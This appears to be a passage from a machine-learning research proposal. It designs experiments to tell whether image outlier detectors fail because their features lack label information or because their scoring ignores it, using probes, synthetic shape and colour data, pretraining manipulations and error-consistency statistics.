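Suppose known and held-out images are equally common, so $H(y)$ is 1 bit. If the best linear probe has an average loss of 0.7 bits on new images, linear classifiers can use 0.3 bits of the features' information about $y$. The features may carry more.

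Usable information can increase from layer to layer, even though the total information about the label cannot. This explains how Schwartz and colleagues could read expressions more accurately from the later layers of their identity network. Those layers rearranged the existing information about the face into a form that suited a linear classifier, without adding to it.

Too few examples can also make a probe weak. Plotting its accuracy against the number of training images shows whether accuracy is still rising at the largest number tested. Trying larger families of classifiers would also help. The experimenter can also add an artificial mark to half the images and measure how faint it can be before the probe fails to detect it. If the probe reliably detects faint marks but not expressions, label blindness becomes more plausible.

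These checks can provide evidence of absence but can't prove it, since an untried classifier might still succeed. Human annotators should also label the same images, in case the expressions are ambiguous.

### Controlled factors

Photographs make it hard to know which features a training task needs. Simple synthetic pictures avoid this problem. An experimenter could draw eight shapes in eight colours, make all 64 combinations equally common, and vary the position and size at random. One network learns to name the shape and another to name the colour, and both are then frozen. Fully compressed features would give these results with nearest-neighbour distance:

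| Network trained to name | Held-out colours | Held-out shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Near 50% | High |
| Colour | High | Near 50% |

Swapping the factors matters because colours may be easier to detect than shapes, in which case both networks would do better on held-out colours. If the features encode both factors but the score doesn't use all of that information, a probe should succeed even in the cells near 50%.

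Contrastive training provides a useful control because the experimenter can turn off SimCLR's recolouring, which encourages the network to ignore colour. If the test shows no difference between networks trained with and without recolouring, it is probably too insensitive to detect label blindness.

The next step is to make shape and colour partly dependent. Suppose known objects are red and outliers are blue. A share $m$ of the red objects are circles, the same share of the blue objects are squares, and the rest have the other shape. If the features encode only shape, the best possible AUROC is exactly $m$:

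| $m$ | Information about colour, in bits | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 60% | 0.03 | 60% |
| 80% | 0.28 | 80% |
| 100% | 1 | 100% |

An AUROC reliably above $m$ would show that the features encode more about colour than the shape implies.

Dependence between shape and colour in the pretraining data has a different effect, because a network may learn colour as a shortcut for recognising shapes. The experimenter should therefore vary this dependence separately in pretraining and in the detection task. If it is present only in pretraining, an AUROC above 50% on held-out colours must come from colour information in the features.

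Controlled pictures also allow a direct test of Long and colleagues' theory for nonlinear networks. They prove, under restrictive assumptions, that a network's outputs become less sensitive to irrelevant inputs as its training loss approaches zero. An experimenter could change only a picture's colour and measure how much the outputs and features change at different stages of training. The theorem covers only the outputs, so the features might still respond to colour after the outputs have stopped doing so.

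Experiments by Long and colleagues on DomainNet and by Reiss and colleagues on faces cover parts of this design. The controlled version with shapes and colours, including the changes in dependence, is a proposal.

### What the backbone saw in pretraining

A pretrained model may detect an outlier because it saw similar images in pretraining, because it learned their labels, or both. A two-by-two experiment can separate these effects. For photographs of whippets as the outliers, the four conditions would be:

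| | Pretraining includes the label "whippet" | Pretraining does not include the label |
|---|---|---|
| Includes photographs of whippets | Photographs labelled "whippet" | The same photographs labelled "dog" |
| Includes no photographs of whippets | Drawings labelled "whippet" | No whippets |

Whippets may also be unusually easy or hard to detect. To control for this, an experimenter could divide many breeds into four groups, give each group a different condition, and rotate the conditions over four pretraining runs. Every breed would then appear once in every condition.

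If pretraining helps by teaching the network to separate the outlier class, detection and the probe should both improve mainly in the left-hand column. If seeing the images is enough, results should be better in the top row, even when the only label is "dog". If the score is the main problem, the probe should do well and the score badly in all four conditions.

In Miyai and colleagues' ResNet-50 results, the backbone pretrained with labels lost its softmax lead over SwAV and half its lead over MoCo v2 when the outliers changed from ImageNet-30 to the iNaturalist photographs, whose classes were absent from pretraining. Labels therefore seem to help more when they cover the outliers' classes, at least with softmax, but the two outlier sets also differ in other ways.

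Balachandran's refitted detectors also show that labelled outliers can be easy to detect. The networks had learned the supposed outlier classes during fine-tuning, and a linear probe reached at least 96% in all 20 settings.

Bitterwolf and colleagues' comparison of covered and absent ImageNet-21k classes is also relevant, but the classes were not randomly assigned to the two groups. The experiment with all four conditions is a proposal. It would be impractical with the largest backbones, because their training datasets are too big to search thoroughly and too expensive to train on repeatedly, but smaller networks would suffice.

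### Agreement on individual images

Geirhos and colleagues introduced error consistency to test whether two systems make mistakes on the same images. If their accuracies are $p_i$ and $p_j$ and their errors are independent, they should agree on this share of images by chance:

$$c_{exp}=p_ip_j+(1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

Here agreement means that both are right or both are wrong. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, $c_{obs}$, with chance:

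$$\kappa=\frac{c_{obs}-c_{exp}}{1-c_{exp}}$$

Suppose two detectors each miss 80% of the outliers. By chance, both would miss 64% and both would catch 4%, for an agreement of 68%. If they actually agree on 80%, then

$$\kappa=\frac{0.80-0.68}{1-0.68}=0.375$$

For 100 outliers, this means:

| | Detector B catches | Detector B misses |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A catches | 10 | 10 |
| Detector A misses | 10 | 70 |

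Independent errors would give a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement would give 1. For two detectors that each miss 80% of the outliers, the lowest possible value is −0.25. With 160 outliers and independent errors, kappa would fall between about −0.15 and 0.15 in 95% of experiments, so a kappa of 0.375 would be good evidence that the errors are related.

This doesn't establish a shared cause, because some images may be harder for every detector. Suppose 40% of the outliers are easy and each detector catches a random half of them, independently of the other, while both miss the rest. Each detector then misses 80% of the outliers, and they agree on 80%, so kappa is again 0.375 even though their errors on the easy images are independent.

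One solution is to group images by difficulty, using human annotators or other detectors, and calculate kappa within each group. In this example, kappa would be 0 for the easy images and undefined for the hard ones, because both detectors miss all of the hard images and so can't disagree.

The results also need a baseline, because high agreement between SimCLR and CLIPN might reflect something common to image networks in general. Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen standard image networks with people on altered pictures, such as silhouettes and line drawings. Regardless of architecture, the networks agreed with one another more than people agreed with one another, while agreement between networks and people was close to chance on two of the three kinds of picture. A sensible baseline would be the agreement between two SimCLR networks trained from different random starting weights, along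 with the agreement between each detector and a supervised one.

The kappa calculation for outlier detectors should include only outliers, because mixing in known images creates false agreement. Suppose two detectors each accept a random 95% of all images, independently of one another. On a test with equal numbers of known images and outliers, each is right half the time, so the agreement expected by chance is 50%. They actually agree on 90.5% of the images, which gives a kappa of 0.81 even though their decisions are unrelated.

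Kappa also depends on the threshold. On Faces, SimCLR with nearest-neighbour distance accepted 95.0% of the outliers at the usual threshold, and CLIPN with agree-to-differ accepted 97.5%, so the two would agree on almost 93% of outliers by chance. Even if SimCLR rejected every outlier that CLIPN rejected, kappa would only be 0.66. A threshold at which each detector rejects about half the outliers would provide many more rejections to compare.

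Low agreement between two detectors' errors doesn't prove that they fail for different reasons, either. One detector's features might encode only who is in the picture, and another's only the lighting. Both would be label-blind, with no information about expression, but they would reject different faces. Geirhos and colleagues treat consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient for a similar strategy. Two detectors can lack the same information without sharing a strategy, so their errors need not be consistent.

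Geirhos and colleagues applied the method to image classification. We propose applying it to unlabelled and pretrained outlier detectors, which would take little work for anyone who has saved the detectors' scores for individual images.

### A few in-distribution labels

If a detector fails because it lacks information about which differences matter, a few labelled images of the known classes may help. Yang, Yu and Desell recommend adding a small amount of labelled data, but don't determine how much a detector would need for held-out classes.

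To test this, an experimenter could freeze the backbone and train a small layer to choose or reweight its features, using 1, 5, 25 and then 100 labelled images per known class. The detector would then score the held-out classes as before. The training data would contain no outliers.

If the features are strictly label-blind, the AUROC should stay at 50% however many labels the experimenter adds. If it rises, the features must contain relevant information. In the earlier model, where only one of 1,000 features separates the outliers, the distance score has an AUROC of about 60%. If the experimenter used labels to narrow the score to ten features, including the useful one, the AUROC would rise to about 95%.

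The opposite result is harder to interpret. Labels for happy and sad faces may lead a detector to rely on the corners of the mouth, while a held-out surprised face differs most clearly in its raised eyebrows. Even if the features encode eyebrows well, the labels would not train the detector to use them. An oracle probe on the same features would help distinguish this case from one where the features lack that information.

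The experimenter should also repeat the test with shuffled labels and with labels for another attribute, such as people's names. If these help as much as expression labels, the gain comes from the extra layer or its training rather than from learning which differences matter.

The proposed test would measure how well detection recovers on frozen features as the number of labels grows, with a probe run alongside. Several experiments cover part of it. *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* compares training with all the labels and training with none, but it also changes the backbone. Fort and colleagues kept the backbone frozen, but their few labelled images included outliers. With a few labels, CLIP-based detectors stayed close to chance on FMoW, but without a probe, that result doesn't show whether CLIP's features lack the information needed or the labels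 led the detectors to use the wrong part of it.

### Predictions of the two explanations

Two detectors probably fail for the same reason if they match the same column on most of these tests. Real features may fall between the columns. For example, a backbone may lose some information about expressions, and the score may not use much of what remains.

| Test | If the features lack the information | If the score does not use the information | Status |
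|---|---|---|---|
| Matched backbones | Detection improves only when the pretraining task preserves the relevant distinction | A better score helps across backbones | Miyai and colleagues ran a partial version; the full comparison is a proposal |
| Oracle probe | Probe and score both do badly, even with stronger probes and more examples | Probe does well and score does badly | Run by Li and colleagues, Long and colleagues, Balachandran, and Reiss and colleagues |
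| Controlled factors | Failure moves to the other factor when the training task changes, and probes fail too | Probes find both factors even where the score fails | Partial versions on DomainNet and faces; shapes and colours are a proposal |
| Pretraining exposure | Probe and score improve together when pretraining teaches the relevant distinction | Probe does well in every condition, but the score does not | Partial evidence from Miyai and colleagues; the four-condition experiment is a proposal |
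| Error consistency | Agreement may be high or low, depending on which irrelevant features each detector uses | Agreement is high if the scores respond to the same irrelevant variation | Geirhos and colleagues ran it on classifiers; its use here is a proposal |
| A few in-distribution labels | AUROC stays near 50% | AUROC rises if the labels identify useful features | Related experiments exist; the test with increasing numbers of labels is a proposal |
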